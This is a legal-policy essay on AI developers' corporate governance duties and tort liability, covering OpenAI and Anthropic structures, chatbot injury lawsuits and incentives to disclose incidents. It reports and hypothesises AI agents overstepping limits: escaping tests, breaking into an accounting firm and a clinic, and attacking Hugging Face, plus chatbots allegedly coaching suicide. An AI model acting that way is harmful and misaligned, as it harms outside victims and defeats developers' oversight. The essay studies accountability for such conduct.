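OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to be public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore delay a launch to protect the public without having to argue that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders.

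Only shareholders, not the strangers, can enforce this balance. They must together own at least 2% of the company or, once its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put OpenAI's expected valuation at close to $1 trillion. At that valuation, listing the shares would lower the threshold from about $20 billion worth to $2 million. But a court will accept almost any balance struck by informed directors with no personal stake in the decision, so the law lets a board protect the public but does little to require it.

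Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Trustees could then elect new directors if they thought the current ones were ignoring safety warnings. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust can resist pressure from some investors but perhaps not from nearly all of them at once.

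The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions with OpenAI before letting it restructure in October 2025. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which kept about 26% of the shares, appoints the directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

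These conditions are stronger than the ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation, because they require directors to ignore the share price rather than weigh it. But a director could still sincerely believe that raising money quickly serves OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same people can also hold most of the seats on both boards. The attorneys general, rather than users or victims, are the most likely to enforce the conditions.

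Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued to undo its restructuring, claiming that its leaders had broken a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. He asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that a jury took two hours in May to find that he had sued after the three-year deadline. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise, so the outcome is not evidence that OpenAI kept it. The Next Web noted that the case also left open whether donors can challenge a nonprofit AI lab's conversion.

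### An incident before a share sale

Suppose Juniper, an invented developer, plans to sell $20 billion of new shares. Ten days before the sale, it learns that its agents broke into a small accounting firm and copied clients' tax records. The firm hasn't noticed. Juniper's bankers think an announcement would cut the share price by 5%, so the sale would raise $1 billion less. If Juniper stays silent and the news comes out later, it expects lawsuits, fines and lost business to cost it $4 billion.

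On those figures, silence is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. At 10%, its expected cost would be $400 million. Directors cannot use this calculation to justify breaking the law. If the break-in would matter to a reasonable investor, for instance because it shows that Juniper cannot control its main product, Juniper must disclose it in its offering documents or delay the sale. But if the break-in is too minor to matter to investors, a duty to shareholders might not require Juniper to tell anyone.

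| Juniper owes a duty to | What it would have to do | Who could be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Assess the risk to the company, report it if the law requires, and not sell shares on misleading documents | The accounting firm, if its losses are too small to matter to investors |
| Users | Warn those whose data or systems the same agents could reach, and fix or suspend the agents | The accounting firm, if it is not a customer |
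| The public | Tell the accounting firm at once, then publish an account that leaves out details attackers could use | Nobody in principle, but it is unclear who could sue |

Shareholders' interests can also conflict, since existing shareholders gain at newcomers' expense if the newcomers pay $1 billion too much. Directors generally owe no fiduciary duty to people who have not yet bought shares, so those buyers depend on securities law. As a public benefit corporation, Juniper could accept the lower price for the accounting firm's sake. If Juniper were under OpenAI's conditions, its directors could not consider the price at all if disclosing the break-in counted as a safety and security question. The company might dispute that it did.

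### Loyalty to some, candour to more

A duty of loyalty to everyone is incoherent, because loyalty means putting someone's interests first and a company cannot put everyone first. If a user asks an assistant to find weaknesses in a competitor's network, the user's interests favour helping, while the competitor's favour refusing. A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests is coherent, but it is not a duty of loyalty, and it is so broad that it is hard to enforce. Loyalty to a user within a task makes more sense. The law can still limit what a developer may do out of loyalty, as it does for lawyers, who must be loyal to their clients but cannot forge evidence for them.

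Candour is easier to owe to many people, since Juniper can tell the accounting firm the truth without misleading its investors. Candour can still conflict with a promise of confidentiality to a client, but Juniper could usually describe an incident without naming the client. It could also refuse to sign contracts that forbid it to warn victims.

A narrow duty of candour also avoids most of the objections to information fiduciaries. Directors would have to obey it like any other law, even if shareholders lost money. It can be precise if it specifies which incidents count, whom the company must tell and by when. The objection that it could make a harmful business look legitimate is more serious. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosing a conflict of interest does not resolve it, because a user may have no time to assess it and no better alternative. That is a good reason to require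 loyalty from agents that act for users. It is a weaker reason to oppose telling victims about a break-in, because the accounting firm could change its passwords and warn its clients the same day.

Fiduciary law could support such a duty towards users who have entrusted a developer with something important, but not easily towards the accounting firm, which never entrusted Juniper with anything. Lawmakers could give the firm a right to a warning by adding victims to the people a developer must notify under an incident-reporting statute.

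## Tort: when promises and knowledge create a duty of care

The accounting firm whose records Juniper's agents copied might still be able to sue in tort. Tort law lets people claim money for harm that someone wrongfully caused them, whether or not the two had any earlier dealings.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

Most claims about accidents are for negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. The victim also has to prove that the defendant breached that duty by being careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

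The weakest part of a claim against a frontier developer depends on who is suing. When a chatbot user's family sues over a suicide, the weakest part is usually causation, because the user may have been ill for years. If the victims of a shooting sue because the shooter planned it with a chatbot's help, the weakest part is duty, because the law generally doesn't require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime.

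A business hacked by AI agents will struggle to show the right kind of harm, because negligence law mostly compensates people for injuries and property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by Los Angeles businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents away, because the businesses had lost only money. The accounting firm would have the same problem if its only loss was the $30,000 it spent warning its clients. Anti-hacking laws let victims recover such costs, but they generally apply to people who break in knowingly, and Juniper didn't intend the break-in.

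### Promises to protect people

In 1951 a barge ran aground after the light went out in a lighthouse run by the US Coast Guard. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, states this rule in two sections. Under section 323, people who undertake to protect someone, even for free, are liable for physical harm if they do it carelessly and either increase the danger or lead that person to rely on them. Section 324A covers services that protect a third party, who can sue if the carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant had taken over someone else's duty to the third party, or if the third party or the defendant's client relied on the service.

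California's leading case is *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.* (1998), decided by the state's Supreme Court. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicity of silicone for a medical device company, and women with breast implants later sued Dow Chemical. They lost because nobody could have foreseen the risk to them when the research was done. An AI developer that knew its agents had escaped before could not easily argue that the risk was unforeseeable, so records of an unreported incident would help a victim's case.

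A published safety framework is less useful to victims than it looks, because courts read undertakings narrowly. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, defeated a claim over asbestos in appliances because it had undertaken to check only for dangers such as shock and fire. A woman injured at a shopping centre argued that its owner owed her a duty because it had hired guards to enforce its code of conduct, but the California Court of Appeal sided with the owner. When contractors were late installing traffic lights, the state's Supreme Court reasoned that the delay had not made the junction any more dangerous than before. A developer could similarly argue that breaking a promise to add a safeguard leaves outsiders no worse off than if it had never promised.

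A misleading test report could expose the testers as well as the developer to liability. The law firm Severson & Werson summarises a 2018 ruling that a safety consultant can owe a duty to its client's workers even if it hasn't taken over all the client's safety obligations. A third-party assessor that carelessly checked a developer's safeguards might be in a similar position.

### Statements that put people in danger

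Sections 310 and 311 of the Restatement cover false statements that lead to physical harm. Section 310 applies to speakers who know a statement is false or know they lack the knowledge they claim to have, and section 311 applies to speakers who are careless. The victim can be a third party if the speaker should have expected someone to act on the statement in a way that would endanger people like the victim.

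The California Supreme Court's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997) concerned letters of recommendation for a school administrator. Officials at his former districts had allegedly known of complaints about sexual misconduct with students, but one wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend" the man for any position. Another district hired him, and he allegedly molested a 13-year-old student. The court let her claims for fraud and negligent misrepresentation proceed. The officials had no general duty to say anything, but once they praised his character, they had to disclose facts that materially qualified the praise. Although the student had never seen the letters, it was enough that the new district had relied on them.

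This rule fits misleading test reports well. Suppose a developer reports excellent results on drug doses in a model's system card but leaves out a test in which the model confused two common drugs, and a hospital buys the model because of the reported results. A patient who got the wrong drug could sue without having heard of the system card, unlike most private plaintiffs under California's consumer law.

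As in consumer law, a factual statement in a safety framework, such as "We monitor every test", is easier to sue over than a promise, because the company may honestly have meant to keep the promise. Silence about an incident supports a claim only if it makes something else the company says misleading.

The student in *Randi W.* also argued that the districts had broken a law on reporting child abuse. She lost on that point because the law protected children in the districts' care, and she went to school elsewhere. A victim suing over an incident that a developer should have reported under SB 53 would likewise have to show that the law was meant to protect people like them from that kind of harm. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, so someone injured in a small accident might not qualify.

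### Endorsing someone else's product

A woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and slipped on her kitchen floor the same day. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), she alleged that the magazine's publisher had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The California Court of Appeal held that a company that endorses a product for its own economic gain and to encourage the public to buy it must take ordinary care in doing so. But the publisher did not have to guarantee every pair, because at most it had claimed to examine samples.

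A developer's own safety framework is not an endorsement in this sense, because the developer is vouching for itself. The rule matters more for outsiders whose names help sell a model. A firm that sold safety seals to developers would be in a position close to *Good Housekeeping*'s, especially if it based a seal on a misleading test report or left one in place after learning of a serious incident. METR's summary in a system card is less like such a seal, because METR worked unpaid and published its reservations.

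Courts have not extended *Hanberry* far. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for an advertised product, and declined to do the same. The victim must also be physically hurt. Severson & Werson describe a shopper who could not use the rule to sue over an allegedly false certificate that chickens had been raised humanely.

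### Warning people about a known danger

People usually have no duty to warn strangers about someone else's plans. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with the patient created a duty to take reasonable care to protect her. The court later limited the duty to warn to cases with a readily identifiable victim.

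Companies that make products have a broader duty to warn about dangers they know of or should know of, and this duty can continue after the sale. In the 1950s General Motors discovered that the brakes on some new Buicks could fail, and told its dealers but not the cars' owners. An owner took one of these cars to a garage, where an employee forgot that its brakes were faulty and drove it into a colleague. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959) that the company should have warned owners.

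The Restatement (Third) of Torts sets out when a seller should give such a warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people who need the warning and assume they don't know about the risk. Those people must be able to act on the warning, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the burden of giving it. AI developers meet most of these conditions more easily than carmakers because they can email every customer in an afternoon.

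An incident that the developer knew about and didn't report is therefore the best basis for this kind of claim. A misleading test report could also support one if the developer discovered the error and didn't tell customers. A framework that promises prompt notices would help show that sending them was practical, but the duty doesn't depend on that promise.

These rules on products don't cover an agent that escapes from an internal test, because the company has sold nothing. But under section 321 of the Restatement (Second), anyone who realises they have created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to stop it from causing harm. A developer that knew its agents were loose in a hospital's network would have to stop them or warn the hospital, even if it had been careful until then.

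### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. Governments bring most of these claims and can ask a court to order the defendant to repair the harm. Many states and cities sued opioid makers for public nuisance, arguing that misleading marketing had caused mass addiction. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product and that the company could not control its pills after selling them. Johnson & Johnson still agreed to pay up to $5 billion to settle such claims nationally.

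Critics say these lawsuits let governments get around the limits of product liability law and leave judges to set policy for a whole industry. The objection about control is weaker against a developer whose agents escape during a test, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, because the company can still switch them off. But a break-in at one company mostly interferes with private rights, which could weaken California's nuisance claim against OpenAI.

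What a defendant knew and said can matter a great deal. In 2017 a California court upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had advertised lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In a case against an AI developer, a government could use a misleading test report in the same way as those advertisements. It could use an unreported incident to prove that the developer knew of the danger. A broken promise in a safety framework would be less useful without evidence that it had contributed to the harm.

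### One accident under each doctrine

Cedar, an invented developer, says in its safety framework that it monitors its agents continuously during tests. One weekend it turns the monitoring off to free up computing power. On Friday night a separate alarm shows that an agent has reached the internet, and the engineer on call ignores it. On Sunday the agent breaks into a clinic's server, which becomes so overloaded that it stops displaying patients' allergies. A doctor gives a patient, Ruth, a drug that puts her in hospital for a week. The clinic also loses $50,000 in cancelled appointments.

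Judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose monitoring would have cost $20,000 that weekend and cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. That reduction is worth $60,000, so Cedar was careless to switch the monitoring off. Cedar could answer that its rivals don't monitor such tests either. Tugboat owners made a similar argument in a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, because few tugs carried radios that could receive weather reports. The court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

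Ruth also has to show that monitoring would probably have prevented her injury. On these figures it would have prevented 60% of such accidents, which is only just enough. The ignored alarm is better evidence, because it gave Cedar more than a day to stop this particular agent. Cedar might blame the doctor for not asking about allergies, but that would probably reduce Cedar's share of the damages rather than defeat her claim.

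| Doctrine | Ruth's claim against Cedar | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Strong, because Cedar ran the test that created the danger | Records of earlier escapes |
| Undertaking | Weaker, because neither she nor the clinic relied on Cedar's promise | The clinic skipped a security upgrade because of the promise |
| Misrepresentation | Weak, because nobody acted on the false statement | The clinic's internet host let Cedar's agents onto its network because of it |
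| Endorsement | None, because nobody else vouched for Cedar | A firm sold Cedar a safety seal without checking, and the clinic relied on it |
| Duty to warn | Depends on whether following up the alarm would have identified the clinic in time | Cedar traced the agent to the clinic on Sunday morning and said nothing |
| Public nuisance | Weak, because the agent harmed one clinic | Agents disabled hospitals across a city |

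Ruth would have a good negligence claim even without Cedar's promise, though the promise shows that Cedar knew monitoring was useful and practical. The clinic would have trouble recovering its $50,000 under any of these doctrines unless the agent had also damaged its equipment.

### What courts have decided so far

Most injury claims against AI developers concern conversations with chatbots. The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The company argued that software could not be a product under strict liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that a federal judge in Florida rejected the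 company's motion to dismiss in May 2025. The judge also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, according to the think tank AEI.

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal. The earlier ruling is useful to later plaintiffs, but it does not bind courts in other states, and it came before anyone had tested the evidence.

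In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). That history makes causation harder to prove but doesn't rule it out, because careless treatment of a vulnerable person can still be a cause of their death.

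In February 2026 a California court grouped *Raine* with other claims against OpenAI, 12 in all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported in October that lawyers expected four new cases to join the group, and described new lawsuits by eight states. The states allege that OpenAI gave a misleading picture of its caution, and cite its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of this. Iowa's lawsuit also includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

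The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, come closest to *Tarasoff*. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, and the user opened a second one. In February 2026 the user killed eight people. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the victims accuse the company's public relations leaders of overruling investigators who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played a part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators had recommended calling the police.

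Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting them. After the shooting, OpenAI also published a statement that it notifies police about an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Because of that timing, the statement could support an undertaking claim by a future victim more easily than one by these victims. In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province itself sued OpenAI that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

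In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Foreseeability is harder for OpenAI to dispute in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its own systems had flagged the user. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, after the user's former girlfriend sued (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But a temporary order is much easier to get than damages.

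### Strict liability and punitive damages

Scholars disagree about whether negligence law is enough. The law professor Bryan Choi has argued for negligence law because it focuses on whether the people who built a system took proper care. That focus suits an assessor's interest in conduct, but the victim must prove carelessness inside a company that holds nearly all the evidence.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to be strictly liable for certain harms, meaning they would pay even if nobody could prove they were careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, which courts treat as abnormally dangerous because they create large risks even when people are careful. Strict liability would give developers a reason to take precautions that a court would never have thought to require. The comparison is easier to accept for a test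 of autonomous hacking than for a chatbot that helps with homework.

Strict liability still doesn't cover the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them and courts might not survive to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one in 20 chance of a related accident that does $5 million of damage. To make the developer bear the $1 billion expected loss, a court would have to add $20 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

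That is 4,000 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times would be constitutional. The award is also proportional to the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate precisely. Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and suggests that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

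Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability makes developers bear risks they now impose on others. Caution about relying on tort law seems justified for catastrophes, since Weil's main remedy would need a change in the law and a number that nobody knows. But courts can already act on accidents like Cedar's, and a regulator may never hear about the victim.

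### Whether liability discourages candour

If a promise can create a duty and an admission can prove a breach, a company's lawyers have reason to advise against both. The school districts in *Randi W.* made this argument, warning that employers would stop writing references and citing articles showing that many already refused to. The court limited the duty to cases with a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury, and pointed out that an employer could avoid liability by confirming only the dates of employment. The articles are weak evidence for the districts' prediction, because they came out before the ruling and several attributed the refusals to defamation suits by former employees.

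The objection is strongest when a company promises to protect people from someone else. A developer that never pledged to report violent users may owe those users' victims less than one that did. The objection is much weaker for promises about a company's own agents, because Cedar would owe Ruth a duty of care even if it had never published a framework. Strict liability would weaken the objection further, since victims would not need a company's internal warnings to prove carelessness. Punitive damages would partly strengthen it again, because they usually depend on what the company knew.

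The law already protects some honest responses to an accident. Under federal rules of evidence, a victim generally can't use a later repair, such as better monitoring installed after an escape, to prove that the defendant was negligent. California has a similar rule. But these rules don't cover admissions, so a report conceding that staff had missed early warnings could still be evidence. California's Supreme Court also decided in 1974 that the state's rule doesn't apply to strict liability for defective products, because a mass manufacturer would have good reason to fix its product anyway. In a case like *Raine*, the family might therefore be able to use later changes to ChatGPT to support a strict liability claim.

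Aviation protects people who report problems. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to a programme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not use them to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days. A similar programme could encourage AI engineers to report near misses. It should protect the report and its author, but victims should still be free to use the company's server logs, because otherwise a developer could make evidence unusable by reporting it.

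Heavier penalties for concealment would give companies a financial reason to disclose failures. Suppose a company would owe $10 million in damages if it disclosed a failure, and outsiders would have a 20% chance of discovering the failure if it didn't. If the damages were the same either way, hiding the failure would cost only $2 million on average. Damages for a hidden failure would have to exceed $50 million to make disclosure cheaper. California already allows punitive damages for fraud, including deliberate concealment, though the victim needs clear and convincing evidence. The higher penalty should apply only to failures the company knew about. Courts can hold companies liable in ordinary negligence for dangers they should have discovered, to stop them from avoiding the penalty by not looking.

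Some of the best evidence on this dispute comes from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits, although the study had no comparison group. Many states have tried a cheaper option, barring the use of doctors' apologies as evidence in court. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice claims overall and may have increased claims against doctors who don't perform surgery. Admitting a mistake may cost less than lawyers fear if compensation comes with it. AI developers might get different results, because hospitals know who their patients are and have continuing relationships with many of them.

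OpenAI published six incident reports two weeks after 30 people sued it over Tumbler Ridge, so lawsuits have not stopped it from disclosing incidents, but nobody outside the company knows what its lawyers removed. A better test would compare how much detail developers publish before and after a wave of lawsuits, both on the subjects of those lawsuits and on other subjects. If developers became vaguer only on the subjects of the lawsuits, the objection that lawsuits discourage disclosure would deserve much more weight.
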